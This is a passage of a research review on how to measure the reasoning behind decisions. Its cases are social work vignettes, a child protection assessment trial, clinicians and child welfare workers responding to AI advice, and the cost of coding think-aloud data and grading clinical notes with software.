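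Lilly and colleagues drew up 40 legal principles to decide what a good social worker should consider. Five came from an earlier consultation that asked 112 social workers what was distinctive about their role. Another 34 came from statutes, court cases and professional standards, and an academic lawyer added the last. One principle is that if a person refuses an assessment or a service, the social worker must decide whether that person is suffering abuse or neglect, or is at risk of it.

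To create cases in which the principles would apply, the researchers then had a computer generate 25 random sets of eight principles, an idea borrowed from a factorial survey on elder abuse. Senior social workers picked the four most realistic sets, swapped some principles for others, and turned each set into a one-page story. In one, a woman with multiple sclerosis has become less mobile. Her husband has been increasingly angry with her, and someone has reportedly seen him with his hands around her throat. She denies that anything is wrong.

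Each participant reads two of the four vignettes and writes up to five judgements and five decisions about each. A scorer compares these with a list of model answers and gives one point for each that matches closely enough. The maximum is therefore:

2 vignettes × (5 judgements + 5 decisions) = 20 points

Social workers get no credit for vague answers. In the case of the woman with multiple sclerosis, "there may be abuse" would not be enough, because they have to say what kind of abuse they suspect and who may be responsible.

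### Does the score measure process?

Lilly and colleagues describe this as a way to measure the quality of decision-making processes, but the scorer sees only the answers. The researchers chose model answers that a person would probably give only after considering the relevant principles, then treated a matching answer as a sign that the person had considered them. Two social workers could therefore both get the point for writing that someone should speak to the woman without her husband present, even if one had thought about the woman's right to make her own choices and the possibility that fear is affecting them, while the other always sees spouses separately because her manager told her to.

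In medical exam terms, this is closer to a key-feature problem than to a reasoning audit. It checks whether people reach answers that experts approve of, so it is an outcome measure, though one that doesn't take years to obtain. It is still useful, but it is not evidence of how a social worker reached her answer.

Lilly and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this assumption. To make it easier to test, they also asked participants which legal principles they considered most important in each vignette, so that researchers can check whether people who name the right principles score higher. Such a link would support the assumption but not prove it, because a social worker can name a principle she remembers from training without having used it.

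The scoring also only partly fits the legal standard. Each vignette has at least eight model judgements and eight model decisions, but a participant needs only five of each for full marks. Since all points count equally, she could in principle leave out the hands around the throat and still get full marks by listing less urgent matters. The law says she must ignore irrelevant considerations, but including one carries no penalty beyond using up one of her five chances to score. Lilly and colleagues say researchers could easily add weights if later work showed that some principles matter more. Requiring participants to address the gravest danger in each case might be better still.

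Lilly and colleagues call the method reliable, but there is too little evidence so far to support this. Eight social workers tried out the first two vignettes and nine tried the other two. The social workers found the vignettes realistic, with average ratings of 6.00 and 5.86 out of 7, but this shows only that the cases resemble their work. Three senior social workers then applied the scoring lists to eight sets of answers. In a second workshop, five others used the lists for four sets and their own professional judgement for four more. They rightly scored alone before agreeing on a result, but the article's main text gives no figure for how closely they agreed before the discussion. It says that the experts' own judgements "seemed consistent" with scores from the lists.

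Two vignettes are also very few for judging one person. If social workers' performance varies from case to case as much as doctors' does, with a correlation of about 0.2 between cases, a score based on two vignettes would have a reliability of (2 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.2) = 0.33. Nobody has measured the correlation for these vignettes. The score is better suited to its other intended use, comparing groups before and after training or a change in supervision. Even then, trainers who knew the model answers could raise scores without improving anyone's reasoning.

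### Grading real assessments

Lilly and colleagues excluded official reports from their search, but one such report contains something close to what they wanted. For the trial of SAAF, which the UK Department for Education commissioned, Macdonald and colleagues devised a detailed scheme for grading real child protection assessments.

In a review of child protection in England completed in 2011, Munro argued that decades of extra rules and procedures had failed to improve assessments, and that social workers needed help with analysis and judgement. SAAF, a set of forms with training in how to use them, was meant to provide that help. The social worker rates 55 items about a family. For 33 of them, she rates her level of concern, for example about the child's development or the parents' care, and for the other 22, the prospects of successful help. She then makes three overall judgements, about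 the harm so far, the risk of future harm and the chance that help will work. Unlike a computerised risk score, SAAF does not add up the ratings or recommend a decision.

Six local authorities took part in the trial. Macdonald and colleagues randomised groups of teams instead of individual social workers, because people in the same office would have shared the forms. In the larger authorities, this meant allocating the northern teams to one arm and the southern teams to the other. Social workers in the SAAF group had two days of training and later a half-day refresher, and were supposed to use the forms in every complex case.

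To see whether their reasoning improved, the researchers collected 174 written assessments from four of the authorities. Two graders independently judged each one on 40 items without knowing which group it came from, then discussed their differences. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.42 on some items to 0.95 on others. The items covered the facts that the social worker had gathered, what she made of them, and what she proposed to do. Assessments in both groups were weakest on analysis:

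| What the graders looked for | Assessments that had it |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the assessment's purpose | 41 of 174 |
| Some link between the family's circumstances and the child's development | 71 of 174 |
| A clear account of how the situation arose or what kept it going | 20 of 174 |
| Other plausible explanations | 3 of 174 |
| What would happen to the child if nobody acted | 37 of 133 where it was relevant |
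| An explicit judgement of the parents' capacity to change | 11 of 126 where it was relevant |

The graders gave credit for any attempt to explain how facts were linked, even an indirect one. Still, they found assessments that contained glaring contradictions with no comment on them. In one, the school had "no welfare concerns", yet both children were generally tearful and emotional. Another family's first assessment described the father as unsafe around children, but a later report recorded that a child was living with him and did not explain what had changed.

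SAAF made no meaningful difference to any of this. Only three comparisons between the groups reached statistical significance, and all three favoured the social workers who had not had the training. With 40 items and a 5% significance level, chance would produce about two such results, so Macdonald and colleagues sensibly conclude that the groups did not differ. The three assessments that considered alternative explanations also came from the group without the training, but three is far too few to show a difference.

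### What the written assessments leave out

The figure of under 2% may understate how often social workers considered another explanation, because they may not have recorded every one they considered. For example, a social worker may have wondered whether a bruise came from football, asked the coach, and left the idea out of her report once he had ruled it out. The Swedish interviews give some reason to doubt that this is common, since few people could name an exception to their view of the problem even when asked. But those interviews were with different people in a different country, and were about invented cases.

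The forms also influenced what social workers wrote. The graders found a summary of who lived in the household in 81% of assessments, largely because most forms had a table for it. One authority's form had no section on parenting capacity, and it was especially hard to tell what its social workers thought about the parents' abilities. A high grade could therefore reflect a well-designed form. But social workers didn't always respond to prompts. One form asked for a picture of a day in the child's life, and the graders never found that part filled in.

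Social workers copied much of the text from earlier assessments, often written by someone else, so the graders could not always tell whose opinion they were reading or how old it was. This makes the documents poor evidence of one person's thinking, but much better evidence of what the next social worker will have to rely on. The missing reasoning therefore matters a great deal to anyone who takes over a case.

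### Trying to connect the grades with outcomes

The trial also tested whether SAAF protected children better. In England, children get a child protection plan if agencies judge them to be at continuing risk of significant harm. Macdonald and colleagues counted how many children later needed a second plan, or a first plan after an earlier assessment had not led to one. Either outcome could mean that the original assessment or plan had failed.

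The records covered 12,899 children. In the SAAF group, 20 children went on to a second plan, compared with 13 in the other group. Adding children who got a late first plan brings the totals to 113 (1.7%) in the SAAF group and 109 (1.8%) in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These figures are weak evidence about SAAF, because many of the children had no time to reach a second plan. A first plan often lasts more than six months, and data collection in one authority lasted only five months. Another authority supplied no data. In the largest authority, the researchers could not link the records from two successive years. Even with complete records, the measure would have depended on somebody noticing further harm and deciding to act on it.

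One difference that did look impressive was that only 11.8% of children in the SAAF group got a plan after their first referral, compared with 15.4% in the other group. The trained social workers may have targeted plans better, or they may have missed children who needed one. Macdonald and colleagues had not chosen the rate of plans as a measure of success, and they are rightly cautious about the difference.

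The result also depended heavily on one authority, where 15.5% of children in the SAAF group and 28.2% of the others got a plan. Without that authority, the figures were 11.2% and 12.0%, not a significant difference. Leaving out a second authority as well made the difference significant again. Because the trial randomised whole groups of teams, a difference that already existed between two halves of a county before the training could easily look like an effect of SAAF.

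Most importantly, many social workers hardly used SAAF. The researchers asked them to complete a short form for each case, but received one for only 15.5% of children in the SAAF group. In 35% of those cases, the social worker had used none of the SAAF tools. About half of those who attended the training left their teams during the study. Others found the forms slow and repetitive, on top of their existing paperwork. Macdonald and colleagues therefore describe their result as "no evidence of effectiveness" rather than evidence that SAAF does not work. The trial does show that two days of training and a set of extra forms were not enough to change how these busy teams wrote assessments.

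Some social workers completed the SAAF forms only after they had finished the assessment. In the authority with the largest difference in plans, this became common in the main assessment team, although the manager tried to get people to start earlier. One senior manager there described staff ticking boxes for things they had already covered. An auditor grading those forms would have seen careful ratings of harm, risk and the prospects for change that had played no part in the decision about the child.

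## What do process measures show about people deciding with AI advice?

Suppose a dermatologist reads a case, sees an AI system's diagnosis, gives the same diagnosis and is right. She may have weighed the symptoms and reached that diagnosis independently, or she may have copied it. Her final answer doesn't show which she did, but the difference matters when the system is wrong, because if she copies its diagnosis she will repeat its mistake.

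How often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they are copying it. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten hospital doctors in Pavia ten real Covid cases each, with a computer's prediction of whether the patient needed to be in hospital. Half of the predictions were wrong, yet the doctors agreed with 86% on average, so between them they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions they saw. That suggests copying but doesn't establish it, because "wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were probably debatable. The doctors also saw each prediction before giving an opinion, so nobody knows what they would have said without it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures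 of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when AI advice is useful to clinicians.

### Recording an answer before the advice

A better design has people answer before they see the AI's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites them. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

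The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's advice to 82.6% afterwards. As calculated from the published counts, 577 of the 736 final answers were correct and matched CORA's. The physicians had given 467 of these before they saw the advice and switched to the other 110 afterwards. The final answers alone would not distinguish these two groups.

The first answers also make it possible to measure the skill of accepting good advice separately from that of resisting bad advice. Physicians took CORA's advice 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and resisted it 65% of the time (31 of 48) when they were right and CORA was wrong. Resistance depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported CORA's wrong answer. Physicians who thought that none did kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept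 it in 8 of 23.

The citations may have misled the physicians, but those who were already wavering may also have read the citations more generously, and the numbers are small. Having to judge every source probably also made the physicians read more carefully than they would on a busy ward. Recording a first answer can show that a physician changed her mind, but not whether she read the cited guideline and found a real mistake in her reasoning or simply gave in.

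### Child welfare workers and a risk score

Researchers can learn what people do with advice by listening to them discuss it before they decide. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a statistical model that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. The model uses 460 items from past child welfare and benefits records, but nothing from the new report. When researchers collected data there, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those scoring 20 had a 35% chance.

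Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the risk score. Those teams were supposed to discuss the report and form a view before they opened the score.

The workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. They tended to ignore the middle of the scale, and one described a 12 as "a very neutral number". They also ignored the predicted chance of removal, although it appeared on the same screen as the score.

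When the score conflicted with their judgment, they usually dismissed it, arguing that it relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to particular risks such as alcohol, or missed the context. One team closed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, after a worker pointed out that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

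Some of these objections were sound, since the model could not take account of an injury described in the new report. Others were mistaken, as when workers assumed that the score reflected parents' criminal records, which the model did not use. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials.

Workers were also much less critical of scores that agreed with their own judgment, and Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a worker questioning one. The model doesn't use the new report for any score, so a worker who distrusts a high score of 19 for that reason should be equally wary of a low score of 2. Researchers could not have found this double standard by looking only at the workers' decisions.

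The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to alert the colleagues who were already looking into the family. Many of the teams never saw a score, so two out of 207 would understate how often seeing one changed the decision.

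A statistical test also found no association between scores and decisions, but this is weak evidence because the estimate was imprecise. Within the published margin of error, a score 10 points higher could be associated with anything from a 60% fall to an 80% rise in the odds of an investigation. The transcripts are more convincing, but they contain only what workers were willing to say to colleagues on camera. They would not show that a worker had become more worried after seeing a score of 17 if the worker didn't say so. One team did say it was worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score", so a score can put pressure on people who don't believe it.

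### Doctors treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it often have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how 228 American critical-care physicians used imperfect AI advice on these decisions. Each physician saw four to six difficult cases based on real patients and chose among 14 to 16 treatments. The AI gave advice on every case but one.

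Before the experiment, five experienced critical-care physicians rated every treatment for every case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
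| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No kind of advice led to significantly different performance from having no advice. The physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendations themselves.

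The panel rated the choice and not the reasoning behind it, so its ratings are an outcome measure, although they don't depend on whether a patient lived.

Sivaraman and colleagues also measured how close each choice was to the advice, on a grid with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Physicians given a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But they also responded to the recommendation's quality. When it was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with an extra drug, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians. When it was good, 21.3% did so, compared with 48.7% of unaided physicians.

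The researchers call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that a doubtful recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and then adjust the plan. That is plausible, but they inferred the reasoning from another measure of choice. They added the analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result. There were also only six cases, and whether a small adjustment helped depended on where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid.

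The direct evidence about process is what the physicians themselves reported. After each case, they could select any of eight ways the AI might have influenced their thinking. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to say it had given them an initial plan, and also more likely to say it had made them second-guess their plan. They also reported reassessing the patient more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In written comments, seven physicians said the advice had made them think harder about the case, five of them in the single-recommendation group. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

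These accounts are consistent with adaptation, but they are retrospective reports about causes, and people often misidentify causes in such reports. Only the comparison with unaided physicians provides an estimate of what the advice changed, and that estimate applies only to the group as a whole.

Even that comparison may be slightly inaccurate, because a physician's unaided case could come after several cases with advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that switching advice on and off between cases biases the results if using the advice changes how people decide later.

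### Grading doctors' written reasoning

Other researchers have graded what doctors write, much as medical schools grade trainees' notes. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT's paid version, and everyone could use ordinary sources such as medical websites.

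The physicians filled in a structured-reflection grid. It asks for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored it like this:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Each possible diagnosis | Up to 1 if it is plausible |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |
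| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |
| Final diagnosis | 1 if plausible or too vague, 2 for the best answer |
| Next steps | 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |

A physician who wrongly lists pneumonia gets no credit for the diagnosis, but can still earn points for correctly noting that the patient has no fever. Most of the points are for reasoning, although the final diagnosis also counts. The graders agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.66.

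The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval, −4 to 8). The grid may have hidden some of GPT-4's benefit. Educators developed structured reflection to improve diagnosis, so asking everyone for evidence against each idea may have given both groups some of the help GPT-4 could offer.

There have been other randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this the only one. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of a customised GPT-4 designed to work with doctors. The trial also scored the doctors' answers to structured-reflection questions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*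 describes a trial that graded 92 physicians' care decisions against expert-written rubrics. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

### Advice that is wrong on purpose

If researchers plant an error in the advice, copying it and reasoning independently should lead to different answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of this kind in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

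Graders used a rubric much like the one in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the other three cases must have averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

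The trial had no third group working without AI, however, so some of the gap may come from the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A physician who ignored a flawed recommendation and struggled alone would also score below a colleague who was shown the right answer. The rubric scores don't distinguish copying an error from checking it and finding it convincing.

### When the AI helps to write the reasons

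In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 also completed the grid on its own, with a median score of 92%. A typical GPT-4 answer therefore outscored more than three-quarters of the answers from doctors working without it. A doctor who pasted in its text would have received high marks for reasoning she had not done.

AI-generated text is a new threat to the validity of any measure based on written reasoning. A justification never proved how someone had reached a decision, but it did show that they could produce the argument. It may no longer show even that when an AI can supply the alternatives, the evidence against each and a sensible next step. A doctor who submits a polished note may have reasoned well, carefully edited an AI's draft or accepted the draft unchanged.

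Blind grading of finished work doesn't show whether AI advice improved people's reasoning. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a trial in which heart specialists compared assessments that cardiologists had written with and without an AI system called AMIE. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment 46.7% of the time and the unassisted one 32.7%. This result is useful for deciding which assessment should go in a patient's file, but it doesn't show that the cardiologists reasoned any better. The problem grows as models improve, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.

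The most direct remedy is to have the person record her judgement and the main reasons for it before she sees any advice, and to prevent later edits. After seeing the advice, she records what she changed and why. The first entry shows her own reasoning, and comparing the two shows what the advice added. The second entry is less trustworthy because an AI could write it. Chanda and colleagues used this procedure for answers but not for reasons.

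Saved conversations with the AI can help to check whether a doctor's reasoning is her own. Goh and colleagues kept such logs, which can show whether she asked about a possibility she had thought of herself or pasted in the whole case and accepted the reply. An assessor can also ask her to explain the decision aloud with the screen off. Two of the doctors in Pavia thought aloud while they used the computer's predictions. Thinking aloud makes it harder to pass off someone else's reasoning, although a person can still read an explanation from the screen.

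Asking people to record a judgement before they see the AI's advice can change how they decide (reactivity), by making them think harder or reluctant to back down. Sánchez suggests that forming hypotheses before consulting the AI is part of relying on it sensibly, but says this idea is still to be tested. The method also needs a clear moment before the advice arrives. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, which leaves no such moment.

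People may also put less effort into a first answer once they know advice is coming. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of decisions made with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. A hospital could look for such a change by telling its doctors that it will withhold the advice on a few suitable cases each month, and then doing so. It could compare their reasoning on those cases with that of colleagues who have never used the system.

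## What do these measures cost, and how much of the work can software do?

Staff time is the main cost of most measures of reasoning, though researchers seldom report how much they needed. For example, a hospital that has its doctors write down their reasoning before they see AI advice must also pay someone to read what they wrote.

Speech takes especially long to analyse. According to *From voice to ink (Vink)* (Tolle, Castro and colleagues, 2024), typing up each recorded hour takes six to seven hours. Coding takes additional time. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings of about two minutes each, or nearly five hours per recorded hour. In the review *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation*, the median session for participants was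 about 48 minutes.

The table combines these figures with some from studies described earlier.

| Method | Participant's time | Staff time | Equipment | Expertise | Disruption to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | About 48 minutes a session | About 11 hours per recorded hour, with one coder | Recorder, spreadsheet | Running sessions and coding | High, because the person usually leaves normal work to do it |
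| Retrospective report | The task, then about as long again to go through a full recording | Much the same per recorded hour | Recorder, and a camera if video is the cue | Interviewing and coding | Low during the task, but it takes time afterwards |
| Eye tracking | About 14 minutes of reading for 12 short cases | No typing, but two doctors marked key passages in every case | Eye tracker, screen, chin rest | Eye-tracking software and the subject itself | High in a laboratory |
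| Judgement analysis | None with existing files (639 from two traffic judges), otherwise dozens of invented cases | Turning each case into numbers | Statistical software | Statistics | None to moderate |
| Reasoning audit | None beyond the usual report | About half an hour per report for each rater | Rubric | The subject, and practice with the rubric | Very low |

The half-hour estimate for audits comes from Melbourne, where raters graded 64 intelligence reports in four days, and assumes eight-hour days. Even with three raters per report, an agency could audit about seven reports in the staff time that one recorded hour requires. But the raters would see only what the analyst chose to write. *Verbal Protocol Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, classes the analysis of speech as an advanced method that needs formal training. It adds that simpler techniques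 may capture similar information in less detail, so they are worth trying first.

### Fifty one-hour sessions

Suppose a hospital wants to record 50 doctors thinking aloud for an hour each, and has two coders. In the "full" version in the table below, people do all the work, and both coders code every session, as in *Diagnosis and management of people with venous thromboembolism and advanced cancer*, a study of how doctors decide about blood clots. In the "reduced" version, software transcribes the recordings, a person corrects the transcripts, and the second coder checks only 12 sessions (24%). That is close to the 25% in *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology*, where one coder coded the rest alone once agreement reached a kappa of 0.76.

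| Step | Assumption | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sessions | 1.5 hours each, including instructions and practice, with one researcher present | 75 hours | 75 hours |
| Transcripts | 6.5 hours per recorded hour to type, or 2.5 to correct | 325 hours | 125 hours |
| Coding | 4.75 hours per recorded hour for each coder | 475 hours | 295 hours |
| Settling differences | Half an hour together for each session that both have coded | 50 hours | 12 hours |
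| Total | | 925 hours | 507 hours |

At an assumed $30 an hour, the full version costs about $27,800 and the reduced one about $15,200. The doctors also spend a total of 75 hours, which may well be harder to get than the money.

The totals assume that a coding scheme already exists and that the coders know how to use it. In *Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026), developing a scheme took two to three months, and several coders then needed about a month to code 24 hours of classroom video. If there were only two coders, each working 160 hours, that is about 13 staff hours per hour of video, compared with 9.5 in the full version here. The coding rate is the least certain assumption, because it comes from coding the reasoning of people doing arithmetic puzzles. A doctor's reasoning about a patient's kidneys might be much harder to code.

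### Turning speech into text

The figure of 2.5 hours for correcting a transcript comes from a single English recording, just under seven minutes long, that took 17 minutes to correct. Tolle and colleagues had built a free program around Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, and tested it on one short conversation or monologue in each of 14 languages. The error rate was about 1% in Chinese, 7% in English, 24% in French and 80% in Tamil, and the Burmese transcript was nonsense. *Transcribing in the digital age* reports that its researcher took between 1.5 and 3.5 hours to check each automatic transcript, but that the study saved an estimated £3,772 in typing fees.

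Whisper also tends to drop filler words, false starts and some repetitions, which makes an interview easier to read but can remove evidence from a think-aloud protocol. If a social worker says "it's, um, no, it's probably the bike", the hesitation is some evidence that she considered another explanation. A researcher who wants to count such hesitations has to restore them from the recording.

### Turning text into steps

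Automated coding could save far more time than automated typing. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They recruited 640 people online to think aloud while working on ten puzzles each, with up to three minutes per puzzle, and another 60 to play without thinking aloud.

Suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 5 and 12. A player might say "twelve and five, seventeen, no", then "five minus three is two, two twelves, twenty-four, times one". The program represents this as a graph in which each point is the set of numbers still available and each line is an operation. One line leads from the start to 1, 3 and 17, where the player abandoned that attempt. Another leads to 1, 2 and 12, then to 1 and 24, and finally to 24. If the player had instead asked "can I make two twelves?", the graph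 would include a line running backwards from 24, because she was working from the goal.

Whisper transcribed the recordings. A language model, given ten worked examples, then turned each transcript into code that drew the graph. A second program checked the arithmetic and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

Two of the researchers also drew graphs for 50 randomly chosen recordings. They compared graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into another and adjusting for size. All seven language models they tested agreed with the two researchers significantly less than the researchers agreed with each other, although the best models came close and usually found the path to the solution. Coding all 4,947 usable recordings by hand would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the models, coded them in under two hours for $74.

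At that price, software could code the hospital's 50 sessions for little more than $20. If both coders still coded 12 sessions to check the software's results, the total would fall from 507 hours to 326. Most of the remaining hours would go to running sessions and correcting transcripts.

The graphs can also suggest why people failed, which is more useful than knowing only that they did. Players solved only 20% of the puzzles that required division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division puzzle had never tried dividing, as far as their speech showed. However, the choice of software affected some of the findings. With Claude's coding, players who set one intermediate goal succeeded more often than those who set none (65% compared with 53%). Patterns like this were weaker or not statistically significant with the other two models that the researchers ran on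 all the data.

Collecting speech cheaply also left 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings (19%) with nothing relevant in them, even though an automatic detector reminded people to talk if they went quiet. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to code, because a program can check that five minus three is two, but it cannot check in the same way whether bruises on both arms suggest that someone grabbed a child. Even in this game, the graphs could not represent a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here".

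### Does speech add anything to choices?

Coding speech is worth paying for only if researchers learn something from it that they could not learn more cheaply from people's decisions. Two magistrates can reach identical bail decisions through different reasoning, so a model that fits their decisions may not describe how either of them reasoned. What they say adds information to their decisions if it helps researchers identify the right model.

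*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information in 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model proposed formulas that might produce the choices, then proposed new ones meant to improve on the best of them. The researchers ran this search ten times using only the choices and ten times using the transcripts as well. They tested the formulas on ten choices left out of the model's instructions and kept the best-fitting formula from each set of ten searches.

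Adding the transcripts improved the predictions for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4% of participants, adding them also changed which type of formula was best. Some formulas first combined the gains, losses and probabilities of each gamble into an overall value. Others compared the two gambles directly or applied a series of rules. When the best formula based on choices alone was a direct comparison, the best one with the transcripts added was most often one that calculated overall values.

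The better predictions are the stronger evidence that speech adds information, but that information may not be about the steps of a person's reasoning. Someone who says "I hate losing money" reveals a preference that would help to predict her next choice, however she makes it. Without the transcripts, the language model also had only nine choices to learn from. With several hundred, it might have inferred her dislike of losses from the choices alone.

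The 69.4% figure is harder to interpret. Two sets of ten searches may settle on different types even with the same data, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often that would happen. It is also unclear whether the first two types describe very different ways of thinking, since both involve working out what each gamble is worth. A second set of ten searches without speech would show how much of the change was chance. Giving the model another person's transcripts would show whether the improvement depended on what the person had said or just on having more text about gambling.

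### Scoring clinical notes

Medical notes are well suited to automatic grading because they need no transcription. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, 2025) describes an attempt to use software to apply the Revised-IDEA rubric to residents' admission notes at New York University and the University of Cincinnati. The researchers trained language models on 700 human-graded notes from New York and 450 from Cincinnati. They also built a simpler program that picked out diagnoses and the words used to rank them. They then tested the best versions on 155 later notes from New York and 92 from Cincinnati.

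The table reports the results with two statistics that are not directly comparable. For New York, it mostly gives the chance that a model ranks a note deserving a particular score above one that doesn't deserve it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the list of diagnoses in Cincinnati, it gives an F1 score, which combines the share of deserving notes that the program found with the share of its selections that were right.

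| Domain | New York | Cincinnati |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses, score 0 | 0.87 | F1 of 0.80 |
| List of possible diagnoses, score 1 | No usable model, so assigned by elimination | F1 of 0.74 |
| List of possible diagnoses, score 2 | 0.89 | F1 of 0.80 |
| Explanation of the diagnoses, full marks or not | 0.85 | 0.75 (ranking, as in New York) |
| Interpretive summary | Not attempted | Not attempted |

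The models recognised very good and very bad lists well, but in New York the model for the middle score did little better than guessing, at 0.57 on the earlier notes. The researchers also had to merge the explanations of the main diagnosis and of the alternatives, because the software could not tell them apart. This is a serious loss, since residents did worst at explaining alternatives when people graded their notes. The researchers left out the summary because it was too complex for these models.

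Schaye recommends the scores only for feedback, which seems right, but a bare score may not help much. The New York team tried an earlier system that labelled notes as high or low quality. Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues report in *Increasing Feedback on Residents Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning* that about 70% of residents looked at their results at least once, but they wanted more specific advice.

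Those language models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones can attempt the parts they could not do. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) had general-purpose models grade 122 summaries that medical students had written about simulated patients. With the best instructions, which included three graded examples and the reasons for their grades, three large models matched the experts' scores 67% to 77% of the time. They also gave nearly the same scores when they repeated the task. They did better on yes-or-no items, such as whether the facts were correct, than on three-point items, such as how well the student had narrowed down the diagnosis.

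By 2026 researchers were using stronger models to score all four Revised-IDEA domains. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, and one of its authors checked a sample of 50 scores. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which used its own rubrics, an automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians at a kappa of 0.86, while individual physicians averaged 0.81 against their colleagues. But both papers graded reasoning produced by AI systems. Notes written by people may be harder to grade because they contain abbreviations, omissions and text copied from earlier notes.

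Results with students are less impressive. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (2026), a model and teachers scored 92 students on how they questioned and communicated with a simulated patient. The intraclass correlation between the model's scores and the teachers' was only 0.51, though the scores differed by just three points out of 100 on average. Nearly all the students scored around 90, so there was little real difference between them for any two graders to agree on. A fairer test of current models would have them score the kind of notes the New York team used, including many bad ones.

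### Copying the graders' mistakes

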